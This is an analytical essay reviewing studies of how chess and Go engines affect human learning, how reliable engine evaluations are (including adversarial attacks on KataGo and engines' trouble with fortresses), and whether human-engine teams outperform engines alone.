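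The researchers call the range of problems within reach the "zone of proximal development", a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Glessmer points out that Vygotsky instead meant problems that a learner can't yet solve alone but can solve with a teacher or an abler partner. By his definition, help is most useful inside the zone. The same confusion appears in the advice. INSEAD Knowledge recommends limiting AI help inside the zone and allowing it freely elsewhere, whereas Knowledge at Wharton suggests giving help only inside the zone. Both can be right only if they mean different kinds of help. For a problem within reach, for example, a learner might get a hint but not the solution.

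The other reason is that students with the button practised less. They played 24% fewer training games, and many said in a survey that pressing the button made them feel they had accomplished less. If learning were proportional to games played, 24% fewer games would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. Their actual gain was 30%, so the missing games would explain 15 points of the 34-point difference, and the other 19 would come from learning less per game. The missing games explain even less if practice had diminishing returns, as it usually does.

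The students pressed the button more often each month, even though they knew what was happening. One told the researchers that using it would not help against human opponents later. When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the students with the button chose no tips at all, more than chose any other option.

More motivated students, measured by the hours a week they had spent on chess before the study, lost less from having the button, though even the most motivated lost something. Knowledge at Wharton describes the motivated students as those who played for enjoyment, but a teenager may also put in long hours to please a coach. Skill did not reduce the loss, and strong players came to overuse the button just as beginners did.

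### Control over the help, or the kind of help?

The button gave students control over when they got help, but it also changed the kind of help, because it showed them the best move instead of just alerting them to look harder. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues) calls the alerts attention signals and the revealed moves action signals. To separate the effect of control from the effect of the kind of help, the researchers would have needed a group that could ask for alerts whenever it liked, or one that automatically saw the best move 11 times a game.

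The title *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* attributes the harm to students' control over their own AI use. Their behaviour partly supports this, because they pressed the button more and more even though they wished they didn't. But the results would look much the same if control did no harm and people learned less from seeing an answer than from looking for one.

An earlier school trial suggests that the kind of help matters a great deal. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey, and Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* summarises the results. The students practised with a textbook alone, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot that gave hints but not the answer. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% compared with the textbook, and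 the hint-giving one by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and those who had used the hint-giving one scored about the same as the textbook group.

Students using either chatbot decided what to ask and when, so giving them answers seems more harmful here than giving them that control. Unlike the chess experiment, the trial also included a group with no AI, and students who could get answers did worse than that group. Students who got hints didn't do worse, but they ended up no better at mathematics than students who used a textbook, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high.

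### Players who choose for themselves

Outside an experiment, chess players choose whether to consult an engine. Comparing those who do with those who don't is therefore subject to self-selection bias, because the two groups may already differ in other ways.

Suppose there are equal numbers of keen and casual players, and that keen players improve by 4 points in a year and casual players by 1, whether or not they use an engine. If 80% of the keen players and 20% of the casual players use one, engine users improve by 3.4 points on average and the others by 1.6. The engine appears to add 1.8 points even though it has no effect, because more of its users are keen.

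Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert of Northeastern University looked for this bias on Lichess, where players can have Stockfish score every move of a finished game and suggest better ones. The latest version of *Who Benefits from AI?* follows 52,251 players over more than five years, with up to 50 games for each. Lichess shows whether a game has been analysed but not who requested the analysis, so the researchers used games against bots, where it was almost certainly the human player.

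Players had the engine analyse about 15% of these games, and they analysed more of their wins (21%) than their losses (11%). Stronger players were more likely to analyse a loss, with odds about 23% higher for a player rated about 300 points higher.

To see whether players learned from the analysis, the researchers gave each game an accuracy score out of 100. The average was 88. They compared each player with their own usual level, as the studies of Go openings and chess computers did. Later accuracy was 0.05 points higher for each loss a player had analysed and 0.05 points lower for each win, so a player would need to analyse 20 losses to gain one point. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert's earlier version from 2024, concludes from this pattern that feedback on failures improves later play and feedback on successes makes it worse.

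The latest version still reports the pattern but no longer attributes it to the engine. Comparing players with themselves controls for lasting differences, such as talent, but not for changes in motivation. Somebody who takes up chess seriously for a month may analyse more losses and also read books, solve puzzles and concentrate harder.

Riedl and Bogert correct for this in two steps. They first predict whether a player will analyse a game from two things that they assume don't affect the quality of play directly. One is whether the player has used the feature before, because someone who has never heard of it can't use it. The other is how many games everyone else analysed that day, which falls when the server is down. If a player analyses more than predicted, the researchers take the excess as a sign of motivation. They then add it to the equation for accuracy, which in simplified form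 is

accuracy = usual level + b × analyses so far + c × unexplained use + other factors.

If the analysis itself teaches players, b should remain positive. But b is 0.00 for wins, losses and all games together, while c is positive. The researchers conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the engine's feedback.

That is a strong conclusion to rest on those two assumptions, and the first is doubtful. Keen players probably discover the feature sooner, so having used it before is itself a sign of motivation. Prior use is also hard to separate from what the study is meant to measure, because a player has used the feature before exactly when their number of analyses is above zero. The study shows that the simple comparison can't be trusted, but it is less convincing as proof that the feedback is worth nothing.

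Most of these players also made little use of the engine. They analysed 1.2 games each on average, but only 29% analysed any, so those who did analysed about four. Four reviews are unlikely to change how a person plays chess. Players who skipped the analysis could also learn from the site's puzzles and opening drills, or from an engine elsewhere. At best, the estimate therefore measures what a little more of one kind of feedback adds for people who have plenty of alternatives.

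### Do engines widen the gap between players?

Shin, Kim and Kim asked in their study of Go professionals whether weaker or stronger players would improve more once everybody had access to a superhuman program. Choi and colleagues later found that the weaker professionals gained more. On Lichess, stronger players gained more. Each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half.

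*Who Benefits from AI?* concludes that access to engines widens the skill gap. But the figures behind this conclusion, unlike the main result, aren't corrected for self-selection. If keen players would have learned as much without the engine, then the engine didn't widen the gap. The researchers acknowledge that motivated players might have found another way to improve, but argue that in practice their advantage still grows through engine analysis. That describes who improves, but it doesn't show that taking the engine away would help the others catch up.

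The difference is also tiny. At 0.016 points per analysed game, the accuracy gap between a strong player and a weak one would widen by only 0.8 points after each had analysed 50 games. Professionals all work hard at Go, whereas people who play bots on a free website vary widely in motivation. An engine may well narrow the gap among professionals and do nothing for the weaker half of the website's players.

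### Openings after 42 updates

Riedl and Bogert's evidence on the variety of openings is closer to an experiment. Lichess made 42 major updates between 2020 and 2023. They treated the 24 updates whose release notes mentioned the word "analysis" as related to engine analysis, and used the other 18 for comparison. They classified each day's games by opening and measured how varied the openings were in the 15 days before and after each update.

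Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the updates related to analysis and rose by 0.19 after the others. It hardly changed at 100 randomly chosen dates without an update. The fall grew to 0.27 standard deviations when the researchers widened the windows to 30 days. Individual players also became more likely to repeat a recent opening the more games they had analysed.

This agrees with the convergence of corner patterns in Go, but it is fairly weak evidence of cause. With 15-day windows, the fall has a p-value of 0.043, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 42 updates came about 22 days apart on average, so the window after one update often overlapped the window before the next. An update whose notes mention "analysis" might fix a small fault without leading anyone to analyse more games. It is also odd that the other updates made openings more varied. Riedl and Bogert suggest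 that these updates improved the puzzles and other training features, which expose players to a wider range of positions. If so, part of the contrast between the two kinds of update comes from puzzles and not from engines.

They also concede that players may simply have dropped bad openings. They don't think this is the full explanation, because variety fell most among players who had used the engine more. But those players would also be the first to learn from an engine that an opening was bad.

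### When the help disappears

Some experiments outside chess do include people who work without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three short experiments with 1,222 adults. The team presented them at this year's Conference on Language Modeling, according to Nautilus' *Mere Minutes With AI Causes a Sharp Drop in Persistence*. In the first experiment, 354 people solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. After 12 problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. Those who had lost the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 73% and skipped 11%.

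Part of this gap comes from a flaw in the design. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with a chatbot could pass that test by copying. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and 6 of the 191 with a chatbot. The second experiment, with 667 people, used a test beforehand instead. The difference in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in problems skipped from 9 points to 3, which could be chance. UA.News' *After AI help, participants skipped tasks without chatbot more often* reports that the third experiment, in which 201 people answered questions about texts, also pointed to lower persistence.

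After the second experiment, 61% of the chatbot group said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 37 people who had the chatbot but said they never used it solved 89%. The comparison group also worked unaided and solved 77%, so the 12-point difference must come mostly from who those 37 people were. Self-selection could just as easily explain why people who took answers scored 12 points below the comparison group, so their lower score doesn't show that taking answers did the damage. Only the overall 6-point gap between the chatbot and comparison groups is free of this problem.

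That gap may also be weak evidence about ambitious learners. Participants received a flat fee and lost nothing by skipping, so some may have seen no reason to continue once the easy option was gone, whereas a club player who wants to win games has a reason to keep trying.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people on logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Each solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle of three sessions, some people could give up 0.1 points, and others 0.18 points, to have a simulated AI place one object for them. Between the first and last sessions, both without help, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people who never had the AI, 1.66 for those offered help at 0.18 points and 1.32 for those offered it at 0.1 points. The gains fall in the order one would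 expect if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak. If help at 0.1 points had no effect, a difference as large as the one between that group and the group without the AI would still appear about one time in ten.

Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. The number of requests didn't predict improvement once this was accounted for. Participants chose when to ask, so keener ones may have worked alone for longer. Still, the finding fits the chess result, where asking for help did harm only when the student could have found the move alone.

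Help can also raise unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people studied with or without an AI assistant and then took a supervised test without one. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

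Self-selection can also make AI look worse than it is. The keenest Lichess players were the most likely to use the engine, but the pupils who care least may be the quickest to have AI do their homework. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* reports on a study of 27,000 pupils in China, in which AI users got better homework marks but scored 20% below their classmates in exams. The drop was concentrated among pupils who rushed, and those who spent as long on their homework as non-users lost little.

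### Why the professionals gained

Go professionals with access to engines improved more than colleagues who had no access during military service, so engine study can build skill. In the experiments where help did harm, learners received it during the task and could use it in place of their own attempt. A professional plays a tournament game alone and opens KataGo afterwards. By then the player may have spent half an hour choosing a move, and remembers the reasons for it. If KataGo rates the move poorly, the player can find out which reason was wrong.

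Lichess players also consult the engine after the game, and they benefited little at best, so timing can't be the whole explanation. Professionals study for hours a day and return to the same openings repeatedly. The best of them also had nobody better to learn from until the programs came, whereas a club player rated 1600 can learn from books, a coach or thousands of stronger players. The chess computers of the 1980s also helped most those players who had few other people to practise against.

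The studies also compare different things. The soldiers had no engine, whereas the chess students without the button had one that checked their moves at critical moments. Professionals may therefore have gained a great deal from engines and still be weaker than they would be if they always worked out a move before looking at the engine's choice. No study has compared professionals who do this with those who look first. Shin Jin-seo's habit of following KataGo's blue spot resembles pressing the button, except that he then works to understand why the move is good.

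Some coaches don't let children use an engine until they can calculate well. Gukesh Dommaraju of India, who was 18 when he won the world chess title in 2024, reportedly trained without engines in his early years. His success shows that a player can start using them late and still reach the top. But he is one exceptionally gifted player, most of his generation grew up with engines, and nobody knows how strong he would have become if he had used them from the start.

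## How far can a machine's verdict on an idea be trusted?

A player who works out a move before checking it with an engine still relies on the engine's score to tell whether the move was good. That is usually sensible, because the engine is far stronger. But the score can be wrong, it can be accurate for engine play but misleading for people, or it can be correct without helping the player learn anything.

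### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It then won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, or search steps, per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at this setting. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

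The adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a team member and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges one kind of shape. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game it puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and this number often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

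Suppose a player loses a game this way and reviews it with KataGo. Players usually look for the move where their win rate dropped. Here the drop comes when the ring is already lost, so the review points to a move that made no difference. The player then checks whether rescuing the ring 20 moves earlier would have been better. If KataGo still rates the ring as safe at that point, it will score the rescue as slightly wasteful, and the player will reject the idea that would have won the game.

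People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on a public Go server. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. A top professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Against Leela Zero, Pelrine won six of nine games.

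### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added a small share of training games that started from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the retrained program, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. They put one program through nine rounds of attack and retraining. They also built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, in case KataGo's older type was concentrating too much on small areas of the board. They trained new attackers against each program:

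| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But no defence stopped every attack.

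Most of the new attacks are variations on the ring. The attack that won 91% of its games exploits a different weakness, which *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can recapture at once. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an opposing group that seemed dead survives. The rule rarely affects ordinary games, which may be why the network didn't learn when it matters.

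KataGo has since adopted transformer networks too. AI Sensei, a website that sells KataGo's analysis, reports that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of them against the ring attack. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable to it, so the new design alone probably hasn't removed the weakness.

This weakness matters little for most players, because such rings rarely arise when both sides try to play well. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program plays only against itself and may never explore certain positions. If they are right, an engine's score is least reliable in positions unlike those of normal good play. An original idea is more likely than a standard move to lead to such a position, though most new moves in professional Go probably don't, because they lead to shapes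 that came up many times in KataGo's training.

### Fortresses in chess

In chess, a fortress is a position where the weaker side can't lose because the stronger side has no way to break in. Suppose White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the right-hand edge of the board, and Black has only a king. If Black's king reaches the dark corner square where the pawn would promote, White can't drive it out, because the bishop never attacks dark squares. The game is a draw, although by the usual count of piece values White is four pawns ahead.

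Engines handle this example easily, but fortresses with more pieces are harder. An engine searches for a sequence of moves that changes the evaluation, and in a fortress there may be none. White is just as far ahead in material at the end of every line, so the score stays high. A game is drawn if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 half-moves away, and the Stockfish search described earlier reached a depth of 50 half-moves.

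An engine's score can mislead a player who is defending a bad position. For example, the player might consider giving up a rook for a bishop to block the board completely, and the engine might score the resulting position at −3. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a Stockfish score of +3 means a chance of winning above 99%, so −3 makes the defence look hopeless. But if the blocked position is a fortress, which the stronger side can't break through, a player who trusts the score misses a draw. One way to check is to let the engine play the position out against itself. If it makes no progress in 40 moves and the score hasn't changed, the position is probably a fortress.

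Researchers can rarely prove that an engine's score is wrong, because nobody knows the true result of most chess positions. An exception is Gardner's minichess, which is played on a five-by-five board. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that this game is a draw with best play, and reports that an adapted version of Stockfish gave scores of up to +6 in completely equal positions. A person would have found some of these positions easy to draw. But at that time, Stockfish evaluated positions using hand-written rules for a full-sized board, so we can infer little from this about the present program.

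*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a more recent example, a computer tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress in a lost position and drew against Stockfish. *Diversifying AI*, also more recent, includes fortresses in its collection of puzzles that are difficult for engines. In one, White can't make progress because the white queen can't move. The researchers chose these positions because engines had trouble with them, so the examples don't show how often an engine misjudges a fortress.

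It isn't clear whether the latest engines still make this mistake. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 in test games, and Stockfish 19 has followed it. But fortresses are rare enough that a program could gain 46 points without getting any better at them, and there seems to be no published test of either version on a set of fortresses.

### Equal for engines, unequal for people

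An engine's evaluation of a position can also be correct and still mislead a player about what will happen in a game. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scores within 10 centipawns of zero and that came up at least 1,000 times in half a month of games on Lichess. Park recorded how people did from these positions in October 2025.

White may do well from a position only because stronger players tend to have White there. Park therefore estimated White's expected score in each game from the players' ratings and the time limit, and subtracted it from the actual result. The average difference is the position's skew. If White scores 56% from a position where the expected score is 51%, the skew is 5 percentage points in White's favour.

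The median skew, ignoring its direction, was about 2 points. Differences this small could be chance, so Park randomly divided the player accounts into two groups and measured each position's skew in both. He compared positions only with others from the same opening, so that an opening's general popularity or quality could not produce the result. On average, a position whose skew was 1 point higher than another's in one group was 0.69 points higher in the other. Chance alone would give a figure near zero. When he used games from June 2026 as the second set, the figure was 0.90.

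In 71 positions, about 4% of the total, the skew was at least 5 points in the same direction in both groups. When Park shuffled one group's results among positions from the same opening, he got about 24 such positions on average. Some of the 71 belong to the same lines of play, so they amount to 46 separate cases. A 5-point skew is worth about as much as a 50-point rating advantage. The positions include sharp gambits and quiet positions with no obvious tactics.

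These skews are large enough to reverse an engine's recommendation. Suppose Black can choose between two moves. The engine scores the first at 0.00, but people with White do 5 points better than expected from the resulting position. It scores the second at +0.20 for White, with no skew. The engine recommends the first move. On the Lichess curve, a 20-centipawn disadvantage lowers Black's expected score by 1.8 points, so against a human opponent Black could expect to do about 3 points better with the second. Even the median skew has about the same effect as a 20-centipawn disadvantage.

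This calculation assumes that the position itself causes the skew, which Park's data can't show. People choose their openings, and those who choose a particular line may have studied it while their opponents have not. Thinking times are consistent with this. In the positions with large skews, the side that does worse spent 67% longer on its next move than the favoured side. The favoured side also moved faster than players in comparable neutral positions, as people would if they were playing from memory. If preparation explains the skew, a player who copies the first few moves without studying what follows will gain little. Park plans an experiment that assigns players to positions at random.

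The study is also an unreviewed preprint by a single author. About three quarters of the games were blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes, and too few were slow games to draw any conclusions about them. The skews may be smaller in serious tournaments, where players have time to solve unfamiliar problems.

Whatever causes these particular skews, we have good reason to expect engines and people to differ somewhat. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), Cerioli, Lee and Servedio find that engines keep more of the board unsettled than people do. Most people will not be able to hold a position that is equal only for a player who can keep several unsettled problems under control for 20 moves.

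### A correct score without a reason

Suppose an engine scores a position at +0.3 for White, who is considering exchanging a bishop for a knight. After the exchange, Black recaptures with a pawn and the score falls to −0.1. The engine's continuation is ten quiet moves. The player knows the exchange is a mistake in this position, but not why. The bishop may have been valuable, or the recapturing pawn may have strengthened Black's centre. Without knowing which, the player can't tell whether to make the same exchange in the next game, when the pawns stand differently.

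The player can check by having Black recapture with the queen instead. If the score returns to +0.3, losing the bishop did no harm and the pawn was the problem. If it stays at −0.1, the bishop probably mattered. The player can therefore use an engine to test explanations as well as moves, but has to come up with the explanations.

A professional who sees thousands of scores may still learn something from them even without reasons, but a club player who checks a few games a month has far fewer chances to notice a pattern.

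An explanation also applies to positions the player has never tested. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack, and the novice can then deal with rings of any size or shape. But KataGo trained on many examples of rings and still lost to new variations.

### The argument against relying on a machine tester

These problems could be harmless if people noticed them and made allowances. Critics of reliance on machine testers fear that people will become less able to do so. Their argument has three premises:

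1. People who stop testing ideas themselves lose the ability to test them.
2. People who share a tester share its errors.
3. People drop ideas early if the tester scores them badly.

If all three are true, a community that relies on one tester will sometimes abandon a good idea, and nobody will try it in enough games, or judge it well enough, to discover the mistake.

The best evidence that people lose the ability to test ideas is indirect. The help button slowed the chess students' learning, but they still improved, so the experiment doesn't show that the button took away a skill they had. The experiment also tested whether they could find good moves, which is different from judging whether a new plan is sound. Nobody has tested whether today's Go professionals are worse than earlier ones at judging an unfamiliar position without an engine.

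There is better evidence that testers share errors. People have used the ring attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so a player who checks KataGo's score with another Go engine may get the same wrong answer. But the programs don't all fail in exactly the same way. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. In chess, Park had Leela Chess Zero check the 1,661 positions Stockfish had rated equal, and it disagreed about only one. Both engines may be right, but they could also share a mistake.

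A shared error can do more damage than a larger number of separate ones. Suppose five groups of players judge a good new idea independently, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that all five reject it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they all rely on one engine that has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting it, each group is much more likely to judge the idea correctly, but the chance that all five reject it is about eight times as high.

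The benefit of having several communities judge an idea depends on their independence, and before AlphaGo the professional Go communities often were not independent. Conventional opinion throughout the profession was against the early 3-3 invasion, so having several communities did not prevent its rejection. There also seems to be no documented case of an engine leading a whole community to adopt a bad opening or abandon a good one. Players' corner patterns have converged, which shows that they follow the same advice, but the advice may have been good.

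Whether players drop a low-scoring idea early depends on how low it scores and what they want it for. According to TechSpot, Hikaru Nakamura deliberately chose a line at the 2024 Candidates Tournament that was slightly weaker in theory but much less studied, and drew. So strong chess players keep some ideas that an engine scores slightly lower. They presumably drop an idea much more readily if it loses a whole pawn, but nobody records the ideas that players test at home and discard.

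A player who discards an idea because of its score may be acting too soon. KataGo has produced a large collection of openings for Go on a small 9x9 board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines scored as draws in the 2024 edition are still scored that way, and that the scores of clearly bad moves have mostly shifted closer to a certain win or loss. But the scores of some variations have changed a great deal, and many of these had been close to a draw. A player who gave up one of those variations in 2024 because it scored slightly worse than another may have been wrong, though one who dropped a move with a very bad score was probably right.

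### Fewer errors, and the example of the calculator

People, however, make far more mistakes than engines do. Go professionals' openings hardly improved until strong programs could test them. A player who always accepts the engine's choice of move will occasionally be wrong about a ring or a fortress, but will be right much more often than one who relies on other people. The community will probably lose fewer good ideas too, since human judges had rejected some that engines later restored.

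This reply is strong for finding the objectively best move, but weaker when a player wants to know what will work against a person. A stronger engine's scores are closer to the result of perfect play, but people will still not play perfectly. When Park repeated his analysis with a deeper search and dropped the positions that were no longer close to equal, the skews in the rest were just as consistent.

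A small number of errors can also take a long time to find. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their adversary did in 2022. This supports the worry that users don't notice a tester's mistakes, but another program found this one, so it isn't evidence that people would find them if they practised testing more. Building machines to search for errors may work better than asking players to rely less on their engines, although an independent human judge might help in other ways.

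Defenders of engines also point out that people once had the same fear about calculators. Pupils who always use one may never become good at long division, but most adults rarely need it. They lose little without the skill because a calculator is nearly always available and its arithmetic is reliable. They still need to know which calculation to do, and to notice when a mistyped number has produced an absurd answer.

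Comparing a chess engine to a calculator works well for opening preparation, because a player at home can consult the engine whenever necessary. It works badly for the game itself, where the rules forbid engines and the player needs the skill that too much help may have prevented from developing. Unlike a calculator, an engine may also answer a different question from the one its user asked. A player who asks which opening to play on Saturday gets the best move for a game between two engines, and still has to work out whether it suits a game between two people.

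## Does a human judge add anything to a stronger machine?

Some chess competitions let players consult an engine during the game. The engine suggests a move, and the player decides whether to make it. If human judgment improves on the engine's choices, a player with an engine should beat the same engine playing alone. Twenty years ago, such teams did beat engines.

### Two amateurs with three computers

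In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a chess engine on a PC. He called this Advanced Chess and hoped it would produce the best chess ever played. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that they drew 3–3, a month after he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. The engines caught tactical mistakes for both players, so Kasparov gained nothing from calculating better. He thought the games were far from perfect because the players had little time to consult the machines.

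In June 2005 the chess company ChessBase held an online "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. When four teams were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player of any kind. A few days later two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the final 2½–1½ against a grandmaster and his colleague, who also had computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the amateurs' ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. By the Elo formula, amateurs rated that far below their opponents would score about one point in 317 games if neither side had computers.

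In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explain how they worked. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, based on their own experience or on agreement among several engines. Each partner then explored different lines on ordinary home computers, and they compared the evaluations of the most promising ones by two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew from long use which kinds of position each engine misjudged.

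Cramton and Stephen sometimes overruled the engines. In the third game of the final, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move on move 23. They moved their queen instead, so that Black would have to misplace his queen before advancing his central pawns, and they won. The win doesn't prove the queen move was better, because Stephen thought Black might already have been lost five moves earlier. They had reached the position through an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games between engines, and they had found a key attacking move in an old correspondence game.

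Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method for using a machine had beaten both strong computers and strong players with a worse method. The amateurs' account makes this plausible, but one tournament is little evidence for a general rule. If the eight quarter-finalists had been equally good, each would have had a one-in-eight chance of winning. Cramton and Stephen admit that they probably had a losing position in one game of an earlier match. The result also fits a simpler explanation. If engines supplied most of every team's strength, a difference of 1,000 rating points between the people would hardly matter, and any well-prepared team could win.

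The fifth tournament in the series supports Kasparov on one point. Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician rated 2163, won it without human teammates, so knowing how to use engines evidently mattered more than being a grandmaster.

### Engines without a human partner

The first freestyle tournament also went badly for machines. Two entries running on the chess supercomputer Hydra failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Kasparov says Hydra was no match for a strong player using a fairly weak laptop.

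In the third tournament, in 2006, three copies of the engine Rybka playing without human help were among twelve entrants in a playoff for the last four places in the final. None of the three qualified, according to the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, who took part. This is weak evidence against engines playing alone, because if all twelve entrants had been equally strong, all three copies would still have failed about one time in four. A grandmaster using an engine also failed to qualify, as did the reigning champions, who used Hydra.

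A year later, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control played alone and came first among 112 entrants in the stage before the final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came sixth of ten in the final. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, won with his wife Iweta, an international master. Rajlich had also won the third event. He knew his engine's weaknesses better than anyone else, so his victories show what an exceptional partner could add, which is more than an ordinary player would have added.

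An engine playing alone won the Ultimate Challenge, a 2017 freestyle tournament, and the best team with a human member came third. Kasparov was still confident that year that a team with the right operator could beat the strongest machines. One tournament can't prove him wrong, especially since freestyle players use their own computers and the winner may have had faster ones. But a person who clearly improved on the engine should have been able to finish above it, so human partners probably lost their advantage at some point between 2007 and 2017.

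### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move and may use any engine. World championship finals give them 50 days for ten moves. This removes the problem Kasparov had in León, where he had too little time to consult his machine.

Seventeen players usually reach the final and play one another once, which makes 136 games. The results of three finals come from two official tables of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*, and a forum post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*. One player lost 13 of his 16 games in the 32nd final, which makes wins look more common than they were among the other players. The last column therefore leaves out the lowest scorer in each final.

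| Final | Started | Draws | Share | Share without the lowest scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009 | 101 of 136 | 74% | 78% |
| 29th | 2015 | 123 of 136 | 90% | 92% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 119 of 136 | 88% | 97% |

The 33rd ICCF World Championship final began in 2022. A year later, all 55 finished games were draws, according to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023). Then the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died, and by the end of December there were nine wins, apparently awarded to opponents who had not finished their games against him. Ten players eventually shared the title. Two of them had drawn their game against each other after 15 moves by repeating the position.

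*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many current correspondence tournaments are drawn. At that rate, a player with 16 games per final would have about one decisive game every three finals. If the better player in every pairing won all the decisive games, that player would score 51%, an advantage of only seven Elo points. In 2005, by contrast, a better way of working with engines seemed to outweigh a 1,000-point rating difference.

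Draws have become more common in ordinary chess too, as players have made fewer mistakes. The Spectator (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. If chess is a draw with best play, two players who follow a strong engine will nearly always draw, even if their own abilities are very different.

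Correspondence chess results don't directly compare a person using an engine with an engine alone, because no engine enters by itself. A person who copied every move from Stockfish would presumably also draw nearly every game. The results therefore show that the best human partners have almost no room left to do better than one another, but not that they make the engine worse.

### What the champion still decided

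Jon Edwards won the 32nd final on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. Players in the final meet only once, so at least one of his wins was against somebody other than the player who lost 13 games. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, says that he thought of the new opening moves and long-term plans himself and used engines to check them. His computers were very powerful, but he denies that he won because he had the best ones. In his experience, engines still plan badly when the pawns are locked in place, especially as the opening turns into the middlegame.

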